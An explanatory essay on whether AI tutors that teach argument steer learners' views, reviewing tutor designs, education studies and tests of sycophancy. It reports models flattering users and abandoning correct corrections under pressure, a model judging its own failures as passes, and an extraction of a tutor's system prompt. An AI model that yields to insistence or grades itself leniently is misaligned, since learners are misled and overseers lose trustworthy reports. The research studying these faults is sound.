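# Can AI tutors that teach argument and reasoning avoid steering learners' conclusions?

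## What counts as steering a learner's conclusions?

An AI tutor is a program that uses a language model, the kind of software behind ChatGPT, to help someone learn. Some AI tutors teach learners how to build an argument, spot a fallacy and answer an opponent fairly. These lessons often use contested questions, which are questions that evidence has not settled and on which informed people disagree. The tutor may therefore change a learner's beliefs about a question while teaching them to reason about it.

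A student might ask an AI tutor for help with an essay on whether her country should tighten its gun laws. She leans towards yes but has little reason to. She pastes in a paragraph, and the tutor calls it a strong argument and adds two more points on the same side. She leaves more certain, though nobody has tested the paragraph. If she had leaned towards no, the tutor might have raised four objections to her draft but only one to a draft for the other side. She might well give way just because there were more objections. Or the tutor might treat both sides alike but give everyone in her class the same few considerations in the same order. Each essay would look fine on its own, but the teacher would read thirty essays that make the same argument.

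In all of these versions, the student's view or her reasons for it change with little use of her own judgement. Steering means changing what a learner concludes by something other than the learner's own assessment of reasons and evidence, whether or not anyone intended it. Because it can be unintended, steering is a wider idea than manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reserves that word for influence that deliberately subverts a person's autonomy, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* ties it to the pursuit of a goal. A student can be steered into a view she has not examined even if the company only wanted to make a pleasant product.

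### What an AI tutor is built from

A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the program usually draws one at random according to those probabilities. Two students who type the same question can therefore get different replies. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, point out that a model can therefore be neutral on average and still lean in a particular conversation.

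Companies turn this text-continuer into an assistant through further training, called post-training. In an account of how it updates ChatGPT, OpenAI describes taking a base model, training it on ideal responses written by people or existing models, and then applying reinforcement learning. In that last stage, each of the model's replies gets a score, and the model becomes more likely to produce the kind that scores well. The scores are often based partly on human ratings. Raters have opinions, and Fisher and colleagues identify both the training text and the raters as sources of political lean in a model, often unintentional. People also tend to prefer models that reinforce their own views, which is one way training can produce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful challenge.

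The company or a developer also governs the trained model's replies with a system prompt, a set of written instructions placed before the conversation. Learners may not know it is there, as OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public rulebook for its models, acknowledges. A system prompt can be nearly all that separates a tutor from a general chatbot. When OpenAI launched study mode, a version of ChatGPT for learners, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) got it to print its instructions and published an extract in *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*. The instructions include "Guide users, don't just give answers," and recommend questions, hints and small steps "so the user discovers the answer for themselves." OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* admitted that relying on instructions alone would make some behaviour inconsistent across conversations.

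The line about discovering the answer suits algebra, but gun control has no agreed answer for hints to lead to. Nothing in Willison's extract covers that case, so the model defaults to whatever behavior it learned in post-training.

An AI tutor, then, differs from a chatbot largely in holding back help. Under the Department for Education's *Generative AI: product safety standards* (2026), which apply in England, learning products should start with hints, ask for the learner's own attempt, and show a full solution only after a genuine try. The worry behind such rules is that help can replace learning. OECD's *How to effectively use generative AI in education* (2026) cites several studies in which students with a general-purpose tool produced better answers while studying and then did worse in exams. It describes tools built for learning as more promising. In a lesson on argument, requiring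 a student to state her own claim first also puts her view on record before the tutor responds to it.

### Why "change nobody's mind" is the wrong standard

A tutor could guard against steering by leaving every opinion unchanged, but a geography tutor that did this with a learner who believes the Earth is flat would be failing to teach. OpenAI's first Model Spec, published in May 2024, included a similar rule. It contained the heading "Don't try to change anyone's mind" and asked the model "to inform, not influence," though it acknowledged that information alone may influence a user (OpenAI, 2024). *Why ChatGPT Acts That Way*, a news item on the release, illustrates the rule with a user who insists that the Earth is flat. The model may reply that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that it is "not here to persuade you."

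In *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, Jonathan Stray (2025) considers what would happen if engineers had many people talk with a model, measured how far each person's voting intention moved, and trained the model until the movement reached zero. This training would penalize changes of mind made for good reasons as well as bad ones, so the model would learn to resist both. It might hide a crucial fact, argue with a user who was having second thoughts, or lie. Stray compares this to an older problem in robotics, in which a robot penalized for any change in its surroundings also starts blocking changes that people make.

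The gun-control student's draft says that gun deaths in her country rose last year, but official figures show that they fell. Learning this might soften her view, so a tutor with a target of zero change has to leave the mistake uncorrected. Its silence does as much to determine her conclusion as a push would.

It may be impossible to teach without affecting learners' conclusions. *Embracing Contradiction* (2025) recounts that John Rawls thought neutrality of effect impossible because educational institutions inevitably influence the social climate. What teachers should aim for, given this, is a separate dispute.

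By October 2025 OpenAI had reworded its rule to say that the model must never "steer the user in pursuit of an agenda of its own." The *Model Spec*'s examples of such steering include psychological manipulation, hiding relevant facts, selectively stressing or omitting viewpoints, and refusing to engage with controversial topics. This version restricts how the model may influence users but still allows it to change their minds, so it suits teaching much better. The rule is still a target, though. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) says that the company's models do not yet fully follow the document. The phrase "an agenda of its own" also covers less than schools have to worry about, because a bias that nobody chose is hardly an agenda but can still influence students' conclusions.

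### Reasons, pressure, selection and framing

If the means of persuasion determine whether a tutor is steering a student, rational persuasion is one of the easy cases. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* describes it as persuasion that succeeds only if the evidence withstands the person's own scrutiny. A tutor that shows a student a study, explains how the researchers reached their result and asks what she makes of it is giving her a reason. If she changes her mind after checking it, the tutor has done nothing wrong.

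A tutor can also steer a learner's conclusions through pressure. The Department for Education's standards list flattery, unjustified confidence, appeals to what one's peers have already done, and guilt or fear as a motivator. None of these bears on a question such as whether stricter gun laws save lives. The standards are a little clumsy because they ban "manipulative or persuasive strategies" together, and a good argument is persuasive, but their examples suggest that the department had manipulative persuasion in mind.

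Selection is harder to judge, because every sentence in the reply can be true. Suppose a tutor lists five accurate findings on gun laws that all support the same side. A student can verify each one, as rational persuasion requires, and still be badly informed. *SafeTutors* (2026), a set of safety tests for AI tutors, counts selective evidence on a contested topic as a separate risk. Yet a tutor has to leave some things out, because a very full reply may overwhelm the reader. Fisher and colleagues observe that even a reply that tries to present every reasonable view depends on someone's decision about which views are reasonable. A workable test is whether the missing material would have changed what a careful learner made of the rest, though that will often be a matter of opinion too.

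Framing raises the same difficulty about wording and order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) discusses evidence that patients are more likely to choose an operation when they hear of a 90% survival rate than when they hear of a 10% fatality rate. A surgeon has to use one of these figures, or at least put one first. Because some framing is unavoidable, some philosophers conclude that deliberate framing cannot be manipulative. The entry replies that passengers in a crowded subway car cannot avoid bumping into each other, but this does not entitle a job applicant to bump a rival out of the door on purpose.

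That reply depends on purpose, but a tutor's choice of words often has no purpose behind it. The tutor has to write "gun control" or "gun safety" or something else, and its training will have left it with a habit. The habit is worrying because the model repeats it in every classroom that uses it, while a teacher who always says "gun safety" affects only one.

Trust is the other awkward case, because people learn much of what they know by taking a teacher's word for it. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) uses testimony to show why "bypassing reason" is a poor test for manipulation, because relying on what someone tells you need not involve conscious reasoning, yet is unlikely to be manipulation. Relying on a tutor is sensible when its statements have usually proved accurate, so a student can reasonably accept a date or a statistic from it. She has much less reason to accept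 its verdict on whether the law should change, because there is no record to check such verdicts against. A confident tone hides this difference, and *SafeTutors* lists replies that present the tutor as unquestionably correct as a separate risk.

Philosophers have not agreed on a rule that sorts all these cases. Each account that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy surveys misses something. Defining manipulation as hidden influence, for example, excludes nagging and guilt trips, since their targets notice them. The boundary of steering is unclear in the same way. Flattery and suppressing facts clearly count, but people will go on disagreeing about whether the order of a list does.

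### Four effects on a group of learners

Researchers can compare what a learner says she thinks before and after a lesson, though they cannot watch her weigh a reason. How they summarize the answers matters a good deal.

Suppose four learners place themselves on a scale from −5 (firmly against stricter gun laws) to +5 (firmly in favour), starting at −3, −1, +1 and +3. The group average is 0. The two opponents average −2 and the two supporters +2, so the gap between the sides is 4. All four then work with the same tutor, which is one of three. With tutor (a), everyone moves up by 1. With tutor (b), everyone moves 1 away from zero, and with tutor (c), everyone moves 1 towards it. Learners keep their starting side, so one who began at −1 still counts as an opponent after reaching 0.

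| | Positions | Group average | Gap between the sides' averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | −3, −1, +1, +3 | 0 | 4 |
| (a) All move up by 1 | −2, 0, +2, +4 | +1 | 4 |
| (b) Each moves 1 away from zero | −4, −2, +2, +4 | 0 | 6 |
| (c) Each moves 1 towards zero | −2, 0, 0, +2 | 0 | 2 |

A directional shift is the average movement of a group of learners toward one side of a question. A tutor that favors one side would tend to produce it. Hardening occurs when learners move further in the direction they already leaned, which might happen if the tutor praised whatever each learner said. Convergence occurs when learners who began on opposite sides end up closer together, which could happen if the tutor gave every learner the best argument against their own view.

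An experimenter who reports only the average will find no effect in (b) or (c), although every learner moved, and one who reports only the gap will find no effect in (a). Real results can also mix the effects. Suppose the two opponents each move up by 2 and the supporters stay put, giving −1, +1, +1 and +3. The average has risen to +1 because the opponents moved, but the fall in the gap from 4 to 2 could be misread as both sides moving toward each other.

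None of these numbers measures steering by itself. A group may shift because one side had the better evidence and the learners saw it. In an experiment by Yujin Potter and colleagues, conversations with several models made people of all political leanings more likely to say they would vote for Joe Biden. Stray argues that this shift alone does not prove the chatbots were biased, because that depends on why people moved. Learners on both sides may also harden their views because they found sound reasons they had lacked. Convergence can come from a tutor that nudges everybody towards a comfortable middle. A measured change is therefore a reason to read the conversations. Researchers also need a comparison group, since some learners would have changed their views just from writing the essay.

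The remaining effect, homogenization, is a loss of variety across learners in their claims, reasons, structure or wording. It can occur even when no opinion changes. Suppose each of the four learners arrives with two reasons that none of the others has, eight in all. One opponent's reasons include living on a farm far from any police station, and the other's include distrust of the state. After the lesson, all four hold the same positions as before, but both opponents now give the same two reasons and both supporters share another two. The total has fallen from eight reasons to four, while the average and the gap have not changed.

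Lessons in argument are meant to make students' essays similar in some ways. Students who have just learned to give a claim, evidence and a rebuttal will structure their essays that way, as their teacher intended. It is harder to justify leaving students with fewer reasons to draw on. Nobody argued against the objection about the farm, but it has dropped out of the discussion, so supporters will not have to answer it when the four learners debate each other.

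## How do computer tutors teach argument, and do learners improve?

In the late 1990s, Arthur Graesser and his colleagues at the University of Memphis began building AutoTutor, a program that teaches by conversation. It asked students to explain things in their own words, such as why a passenger can hurt her neck when her car is hit from behind. For each question, the researchers listed the points of a good answer and common mistakes. AutoTutor compared what a student typed with these lists, hinted at whatever was missing and corrected the mistakes. The team reported average learning gains of about 0.8 standard deviations in subjects such as physics and computer literacy. A gain of that size would lift an average student above nearly four-fifths of a comparison group.

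In 2011 the computer scientist Kurt VanLehn reviewed experiments, mostly in science and mathematics, that compared tutoring with no tutoring. Human tutors raised scores by 0.79 standard deviations, and programs that responded to each step of a student's work raised them by 0.76.

Contested questions have no list of right answers like the one AutoTutor used for physics, so people who taught argument by computer needed another source of material. The psychologist Deanna Kuhn had pupils argue with each other. In a programme that she and Amanda Crowell described in 2011, pairs of middle-school pupils debated by computer chat with pairs who held the opposite view, on a series of topics over three years. In essays on a new topic, Kuhn's pupils were more likely than a comparison class to address the other side's case.

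Simon Cullen and colleagues (2018) used written texts instead. In a twelve-week university seminar, students used software to draw maps of other people's arguments, showing which statement supported which. They improved on logical reasoning questions from the American law school admission test by 0.71 standard deviations more than students outside the seminar. The researchers did not assign students at random, so some of that difference may reflect who took the course. (Cullen later helped to create Sway, in which an AI facilitator joins students discussing contested issues.)

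None of this software had to invent an objection. A tutor built on a language model may do so several times in a lesson.

### The steps of a lesson in argument

Many tutors of argument use the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's scheme, which divides an argument into a claim, the grounds (the evidence for the claim) and the warrant (the often unstated assumption that connects the grounds to the claim). Suppose the student with the gun-law essay writes that her country should tighten its laws because a neighbouring country did so and its gun deaths fell. Her warrant is that the law caused the fall and would have the same effect at home. A lesson on her paragraph might have five steps.

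| Step | What the tutor does with her essay | What the tutor has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Elicit a claim | Asks what she thinks the law should be | Very little beyond the wording |
| Ask for reasons | Asks why she thinks so | When a reason is good enough to move on |
| Expose an assumption | Asks how she knows that the law caused the fall | Which assumption to question |
| Raise a counterargument | Suggests that criminals may get guns illegally anyway | Which objection to raise, and how strongly to put it |
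| Ask for a revision | Asks her to rewrite the paragraph | What counts as having answered the objection |

A tutor can take the first two steps knowing almost nothing about guns, but from the third step on it has to choose which points to raise. The student's paragraph assumes both that the law worked and that the two countries are alike, and she may never think about whichever assumption the tutor doesn't mention. The tutor has the most choice in the fourth step. Some objections to stricter gun laws are much better than others, and a student who sees only a weak one will think her opponents have little to say.

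The tutor's choice of when to stop asking for revisions is easier to overlook. If it accepts one learner's first revision but asks a classmate arguing the other side to revise three more times, it has treated them unequally, even if each of its comments was fair. Questions can also steer a learner toward a conclusion while seeming open-ended.

LFTutor, described in *Tackling the Root of Misinformation by Teaching Laypeople about Logical Fallacies* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026), follows these steps closely. It teaches people to recognize fallacies, which are flawed but persuasive patterns of reasoning. The learner defends a passage from a US presidential debate, and the tutor tries to show that its reasoning fails. In one example, the learner defends the claim that a candidate is unfit because his friend was involved in scandals. The tutor challenges the warrant by asking for a case in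 which the friend's actions directly harmed the candidate's performance.

LFTutor keeps a list of the points on which it and the learner disagree. If the learner repeats an old point with an old example, it asks for something new. Otherwise, it identifies what the learner's reply lacks and makes one of four moves, in a fixed order of priority. It explains the flaw if the learner asks about it, requests evidence if there is none, questions a missing or unclear assumption, and refutes the argument only once it is complete. A second model then checks that the tutor's reply makes the chosen move.

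Both the order and the check seem to help. Without the check, the tutor properly asked for evidence in 55% of simulated conversations instead of 96%. When Shi and colleagues put refutation first, the tutor actively guided the conversation in only 23% of cases, down from 44%. But these rules determine only the type of move that comes next, and the language model still selects which assumption to question and what refutation to give.

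*Critical Inker* (Hugenroth, Danry and Maes, 2026) describes a writing tool that leaves the model less to make up. The tool gives no feedback while someone drafts an essay. It then identifies the claims and reasons and checks whether each reason, if true, would support its claim. A chatbot goes through the reasons that fail this check one at a time, asking the writer how each supports its claim. It is instructed not to correct her directly, and it adds a reminder to the draft only after she has described the problem in her own words.

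The tool draws its questions from the writer's own sentences, so it has little need to introduce facts or objections. But it judges the writer's logic before asking anything, and that judgment can be wrong. When Hugenroth and colleagues tested the model on 100 short pairs of sentences, it judged the logic correctly in 87% of them. If it misjudges a sound link in an essay, its questions may prompt the writer to look for a fault that isn't there. One person who tried the tool had a milder complaint, that it asked a question the next few sentences of the essay had already answered.

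### What recent tutors have achieved

Shi and colleagues first ran a pilot that shows why a tutor needs this kind of design. They gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, a short instruction to teach about fallacies, and had it hold 100 conversations with another copy of GPT-4o playing the student. In 90% of the conversations, the teacher relied on a single strategy, suggesting that the student consider the broader context and balanced perspectives. In 53%, it never openly challenged the student. In 35%, it went off topic, for instance by proposing solutions to the political problem in the passage.

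That last failing matters for steering as well as teaching, because the tutor has started to propose its own policies when it should be examining one politician's reasoning. The advice to look for balance is less worrying, but it fits any passage and so teaches little about this one. Newer models may well do better than GPT-4o did.

LFTutor, which also ran on GPT-4o, did better than the plain model. Over 1,000 simulated conversations, it avoided each of eight faults 84.5% of the time on average, compared with 31.2% for the plain model and 61.5% for a version whose instructions warned about the faults. Another language model scored the conversations, after the team had checked its judgements against people's. Twenty volunteers who argued with both LFTutor and the plain model rated LFTutor's helpfulness at 4.15 out of 5 and the plain model's at 3.35.

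The volunteers also argued quite differently from the simulated students. They appealed to emotion, offered counterexamples and were less consistent, which is a reason to be careful with results from simulations. Helpfulness ratings also don't show that people learned. To test that, researchers would have to give people a new passage and see whether they could find the fallacy without help.

The Critical Inker pilot was smaller still, with seven people, four of whom used the Socratic chatbot. Some liked having to think for themselves. Four people's comments can't support much of a conclusion, and Hugenroth and colleagues call for further study.

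In a class at Luleå University of Technology in Sweden, students criticized a language model's arguments, the reverse of the usual arrangement. Adewumi, Liwicki and colleagues (2026), in *Counterargument for Critical Thinking as Judged by AI and Humans*, asked 36 master's students to choose one of four theses and have a language model argue for it. The students then had six days to write a rebuttal of at least 300 words, without AI and with academic references. The teacher gave the 35 valid rebuttals an average of 4.3 out of 5 for logic.

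Adewumi and colleagues conclude from the logic in students' rebuttals that the exercise promotes critical thinking. This doesn't follow, because the master's students may already have been able to write logical rebuttals, and the study has no earlier test or comparison group to rule this out. The exercise still has some merit as a teaching method, since the student has to supply the counterargument.

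*Debate Guru* (Nadan, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports on about 50 pupils at two summer schools who used a debating tutor that produces sample arguments, plays the opponent and comments on speeches. The pupils rated their own skills and confidence on a seven-point scale before and after, and the average rating rose by 1.32 points at one school and 2.11 at the other. These are large rises, but there was no control group, and pupils who have just spent a summer course practising debate would probably feel more confident with or without AI. Two of the report's authors work for the company behind the tutor.

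The best-designed of these recent studies tested tutors that taught programming rather than argument. In *Reflective Dialogue or Prompt Refinement?*, Brender, El-Hamamsy and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned students on a graduate robotics course to one of two tutors for three lab sessions over six weeks. One tutor used the Socratic method, answering requests for help with open questions. The other made students improve their prompts (written requests to the model), then answered them directly. The analysis covers the 66 students who attended the third session.

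In the first session the Socratic group did worse on the programming tasks, and neither of the first two sessions showed a difference in learning. In the third, the Socratic group's scores rose 0.72 standard deviations more than the other group's from the pre-lab test to the post-lab test, but it had started 0.52 behind, so it finished only about 0.2 ahead. Groups that start unusually low often catch up somewhat anyway, and a difference that appears in only one of three sessions is weak evidence.

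For a later project, 52 students used a chatbot with no tutoring rules. Of the 29 who had used the Socratic tutor, 13 mostly asked for explanations and concepts, compared with 4 of the 23 from the other group. The Socratic group may have kept the habit of asking why. Students nonetheless thought the prompt tutor had taught them more, so a school that chose between the two by asking its students might pick the wrong one.

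It is hard to say how far this carries over to argument. A student who follows a bad hint while programming a robot will find out when she runs her code, but no similar test would show her that she had accepted a bad objection to her essay on gun laws.

### The wider record

These studies are small, and the more encouraging results in the larger literature may not be reliable. Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, counts 39 papers that each pool the results of many experiments on AI in education. All 39 report substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a community college professor, examined 14 of the papers and found serious flaws in every one. Some of the experiments they pooled were not useful tests of AI. One compared nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI to students who had no study sessions.

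A stricter review gives a more mixed picture. For the AI Hub for Education's *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (November 2026), Walker, Fesler and colleagues at Stanford searched a collection of 1,686 papers and accepted only 52 as strong evidence of cause and effect, 42 of them on tools for students. This update added 868 papers, of which 201 were randomized trials or similar designs but only 32 met the reviewers' standard.

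Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand something than when it did the work for them, though neither use helped consistently. In one trial with 211 American undergraduates, those who studied an unfamiliar topic with AI knew more about it a week later, but their unaided writing was no better overall. Students often enjoyed AI tools that taught them nothing extra. Reviewers found no evidence yet on whether gains last beyond the short term.

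The review also gives some reason to doubt that withholding answers is always good teaching. In a trial with 199 American college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation scored higher afterwards than those whose chatbot began with encouragement and hints. But in an earlier study of Turkish high-school students, a tutor that gave hints worked better than an ordinary chatbot. Walker and colleagues suggest that the quality of the guidance may explain the difference, since teachers supplied the hints in the Turkish study.

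*Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes two studies of AI tools in education by Jing Liu of the University of Maryland. In the first, middle-school pupils who regularly used an AI maths tutor scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar pupils who used it less or not at all, though the regular users may have been keener. In the second, Liu randomly chose 15 of 30 university professors to add an AI assistant to their courses, and the assistant hurt students' grades. These studies provide little evidence about tutors that teach argument, but they do show that developers shouldn't assume such tutors work.

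### Did anyone ask what the learners concluded?

None of the recent tutoring studies described here reports whether learners' opinions on a contested question changed. The older results cover physics, reasoning tests and essay quality. Walker and colleagues sort the outcomes in their review into academic subjects and social-emotional effects such as confidence, with no category for opinions.

Several of the studies missed an obvious opportunity to check whether learners changed their views. At one of the Debate Guru schools, pupils discussed Chekhov's *The Bet*, a story that opens with a quarrel over capital punishment. The survey asked about their confidence, their arguments, their broader thinking and the AI tools. One more question, on whether the state should execute murderers, would have shown whether the class's views on the death penalty had shifted.

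At Luleå every student had to argue against the thesis they were given. This is harmless for one of the four theses, that a statistically non-significant result means "no difference", because it is a well-known mistake. But 14 students had to argue against the thesis that humans are born with an innate capacity for language, which linguists still dispute. Students who agreed with the AI's argument still had to write that it was wrong, and they were marked partly on whether their position was correct. Writing the case for one side may well move a person towards it, but the study did not measure what the students believed.

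Shi and colleagues came closest to addressing the question. They chose two debate passages that their volunteers had voted logically valid, then had tutors try to convince the volunteers otherwise. The researchers therefore knew in advance which way the tutors were meant to move the volunteers, and they counted it as a fault if a tutor changed its own position. This is reasonable if the passage really contains a fallacy. But a bad argument can have a true conclusion, and a learner who sees the flaws in a candidate's reasoning may also turn against the candidate's policy. If most of the examples came from one party, a class could learn to spot fallacies and also drift towards the other party.

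One trial in the Stanford review measured students' trust in AI, which affects how easily a tutor can steer them. Among 42 American undergraduates, those who had to answer a question themselves before consulting AI later rated it less credible than did those who could use it freely. This modestly supports asking learners to state their claims first, though the evidence on whether delaying AI help improves learning is mixed.

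Better test scores cannot replace the missing measurements of students' opinions, because two classes could improve equally at analysing arguments while only one moved two points towards supporting stricter gun laws. Greater skill might even make students' views more entrenched, since a student who has learned to answer objections can use that skill to protect a view she has never seriously doubted. Most of the evidence on whether chatbots change people's opinions comes from persuasion researchers, who, unlike tutoring researchers, routinely ask people for their opinions before and after a conversation.

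## Do AI tutors give in to learners, and does that harden learners' views?

An AI tutor can change what a learner thinks by giving in to the learner as well as by pushing its own view. Suppose the tutor tells the gun-law student that the example of one neighbouring country proves little. She answers that her teacher liked the example, and the tutor withdraws its criticism and praises the paragraph. She may leave more confident in her argument even though it hasn't improved.

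### How training comes to reward agreement

Sycophancy probably comes at least partly from the human ratings used in training. Raters often compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and a second model learns from their choices how to score new replies. If raters pick the more agreeable of two equally accurate replies 55% of the time, the assistant can end up giving the agreeable reply much more often than that, because training keeps moving it toward whichever reply scores higher.

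Raters do seem to prefer replies that agree with them. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, cite evidence that people's recorded choices can favour such replies even when they are no more truthful. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model fawn over users. The company later said that new training on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check.

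Ratings may not be the only reason models give in to users. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, suggest that a model may treat a request for help as a request for confirmation, or continue the user's line of thought because coherent text usually does. Nobody has yet worked out how much each cause contributes.

Experiments show why a company that follows its users' ratings might end up with an agreeable product. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or did not. People rated the endorsing model's answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. Naveed and Fain told a model to put accuracy before agreement while staying respectful.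 People who discussed policy with it rated their satisfaction at 3.76 out of 5, compared with 4.41 for the unmodified model, and trusted it less.

The accuracy-first model may have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain could not separate the effect of its tone from the effect of its disagreement. According to Fortune (2026), Cheng's colleague Cinoo Lee told reporters that delivering the same content more neutrally made no difference in their own experiments.

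However, people want agreement only up to a point. Naveed and Fain found that two models with extra sycophancy scored no better than the unmodified one. In a larger experiment, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) found that people rated a more sycophantic model as slightly less useful and less enjoyable than an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann also tested 102 other models and saw no rise in sycophancy since 2024. Companies may already have found roughly how much sycophancy users like.

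That amount could still be too high for teaching. A tutor has to tell learners when they are wrong, and it is hard for learners to notice when it doesn't. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk*, describe tutoring as "high-trust, low-verification". They don't measure this, but it is plausible, since a student who could easily check a tutor's answers would have less need of one. Naveed and Fain also mention an experiment by Jessica Bo and colleagues in which sycophantic help made it harder for people to correct their misconceptions in a technical task.

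### When the learner is wrong

Kasneci and Kasneci built a test called EduFrameTrap to measure how often tutors abandon a correction under pressure. They used one language model to write common misconceptions and another to filter them, leaving 360, split equally among mathematics, physics, economics, chemistry, biology and computer science. In each conversation, a simulated student states the misconception, the tutor replies, the student presses for agreement, and the tutor replies again. The test scores only the tutor's last reply.

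The student applies one of three kinds of pressure. She may defend the mistake with jargon too advanced for the lesson, as when a beginner in physics cites relativity to justify an error about everyday motion. She may appeal to authority ("my notes say I'm right") or ask the tutor to spare her feelings ("please don't tell me I'm wrong"). She also speaks with low, medium or high confidence. Combining the three kinds of pressure with the three confidence levels gives nine conversations per misconception, or 3,240 in all.

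Kasneci and Kasneci reserved 252 of the misconceptions for the final test and ran it on two models from late 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. GPT-5.2 gave in 14.2% of the time and Claude 14.0%, but the two models had quite different weaknesses.

| Pressure from the student | GPT-5.2 gave in | Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave in |
|---|---|---|
| Misplaced jargon | 7.7% | 17.9% |
| Appeal to authority | 16.8% | 15.3% |
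| Plea to spare her feelings | 18.1% | 8.9% |

GPT-5.2 gave in less often to jargon and Claude less often to anxious students, so a school that tested only one of these would choose the tutor that was weaker against the other. The rates also varied by subject. Claude gave in to jargon in 30.2% of chemistry conversations, and GPT-5.2 gave in to 28.6% of the pleas from economics students. The economics result is a little worrying for lessons on argument, because economics is the closest of the six subjects to politics.

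The models did not consistently give in more often when the student sounded more confident. When she appealed to authority or pleaded, GPT-5.2 gave in 16% to 20% of the time, whether she sounded hesitant or certain. Claude accepted misplaced jargon most often from the least confident student, at 27.0%, compared with 12.3% and 14.3% at the two higher confidence levels.

The two models also judged the replies, and GPT-5.2 was the more lenient judge. It flagged none of its own replies as failures, although the final count included 322 of them. It flagged 5.3% of Claude's replies, while Claude flagged 13.9% of its own. A developer who relied on GPT-5.2 alone to check a tutor built on GPT-5.2 would have concluded that the tutor never gave in.

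Kasneci and Kasneci read the 530 replies on which the judges disagreed and ruled 520 of them failures. They also read 98 replies on which the judges had agreed and changed 10 from a pass to a failure. If the judges missed failures at that rate throughout, the true figure would be above 20%. But the count depends heavily on how Kasneci and Kasneci, who also designed the test, distinguished tact from giving in.

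Kasneci and Kasneci also answer three objections. The first is that polite agreement is a product flaw that better instructions can fix, and that calling it a safety problem stretches the term. The second is that tutors should often defer to the classroom, since a teacher may have good reasons for a particular notation or simplification. The third is that blunt correction can put learners off, so softening it may be good teaching. In reply, they accept that tact and deference have their place, and they count a reply as a failure only if it endorses or substantially blurs a misconception after the student has pressed for agreement.

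This deals well with the objection about deference, because a teacher's notation is not a misconception, but less well with the worry about discouraging learners. A student who keeps working after a slightly unclear correction might learn more than one who gives up after a clear one, and EduFrameTrap cannot show whether this happens because no real students took part. Kasneci and Kasneci acknowledge that they have not shown that tutors' failures on the test leave students with lasting misconceptions. They also do not claim that their figures apply to other tutors, especially those specially trained for teaching. They scored only the tutor's second reply, so the results do not show how often its first reply was also wrong.

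An earlier test found that a model can give way before the student applies any pressure. In *Check My Work?*, Arvin (2025) put 14,042 multiple-choice questions to five OpenAI models, sometimes adding a remark such as "Is it" followed by one of the answers. For the smallest model, GPT-4.1-nano, accuracy rose by up to 15 percentage points when the student mentioned the right answer and fell by up to 15 when the student mentioned a wrong one. The effect was smaller in larger models. These models are now old, and they had to reply with a single letter, which is very different from tutoring. Arvin's point about fairness still applies wherever the effect occurs, because students who already know the answer get better help than those who do not. Free versions of ChatGPT sometimes ran on the smaller models, so students who could not pay may have been affected most.

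### When there is no answer key

EduFrameTrap can count failures because each of its questions has a right answer, but the question of whether the student's country should tighten its gun laws has none. If the tutor first doubts that new laws would help and then agrees with her after reading her paragraph, it may have flattered her, or it may have responded to a good argument.

Researchers have given opposite names to models' tendency to change position in response to arguments. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) asked nine models neutrally worded questions on 107 contested issues, with and without published arguments for one side or both. The models changed their positions on many issues according to the arguments supplied, and Triedman and Shmatikov call this open-mindedness. In *Echoes of Agreement*, Kaur (2025) ran a similar test on four models with 62 political statements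 and calls the behaviour a sycophantic tendency. On a scale from −2 (strong disagreement) to +2 (strong agreement), Mistral, one of the four models, averaged −0.28 with no argument, +0.79 after a supporting argument and −0.58 after an opposing one.

Neither name quite fits. Both experiments presented the arguments as material to consider, not as the user's own opinion, so the models were not clearly agreeing with anybody. But a model that moves toward whichever argument it saw last is not weighing the two sides in the way "open-minded" suggests. Kaur did find that an argument's strength affected how often models moved toward it, so they may have been responding partly to its content.

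*MILLSTONE* found that Anthropic's Claude models of the time, Opus 4 in particular, often refused to take a side, and did so in 83% of trials on gun control. They refused far less often when the question came with any arguments, even a balanced set. A tutor could therefore look neutral when a school tests it with questions alone but still take a side when a student pastes in her draft.

Naveed and Fain measured agreement with the user more directly. They gave GPT-5.4-mini, with no special instructions, two-choice questions on philosophy, politics and language technology research, and told it which answer the user favoured. It chose that answer in 72% to 80% of cases, compared with the roughly 50% expected if the user's view had no influence. They also asked for feedback on arguments, mathematical work and poems. When the user claimed to have written the piece, the feedback was more positive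 in nearly 80% of the comparisons that were not ties. When the user professed to really like it, the figure was 95%.

Penn State describes a study in which models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer those views from the conversation. A lesson in argument makes the student's views easy to infer, because the tutor begins by asking what she thinks and she then submits a draft that is plainly her own. Asking for a claim first is useful because it puts her view on record, but it also shows a sycophantic tutor which side to favour.

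A teacher would want a tutor that changes its assessment when the student gives it a reason, but not when she merely insists. Basta, Haghighi and colleagues (2026), in *Correction or Manipulation?*, come closest to testing for this, though on questions with right answers. For each of seven models, they first found questions that the model answered consistently, some correctly and some incorrectly. A simulated user then disagreed, giving a wrong answer when the model had been right and the correct answer when it had been wrong. The user asserted an answer, claimed expertise, repeated the answer or cited a textbook, but never explained why the answer was correct. A careful model would recheck the question and change its answer only if it found a mistake.

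To score the models, Basta and colleagues borrow a measure called sensitivity, written d′, from research on perception:

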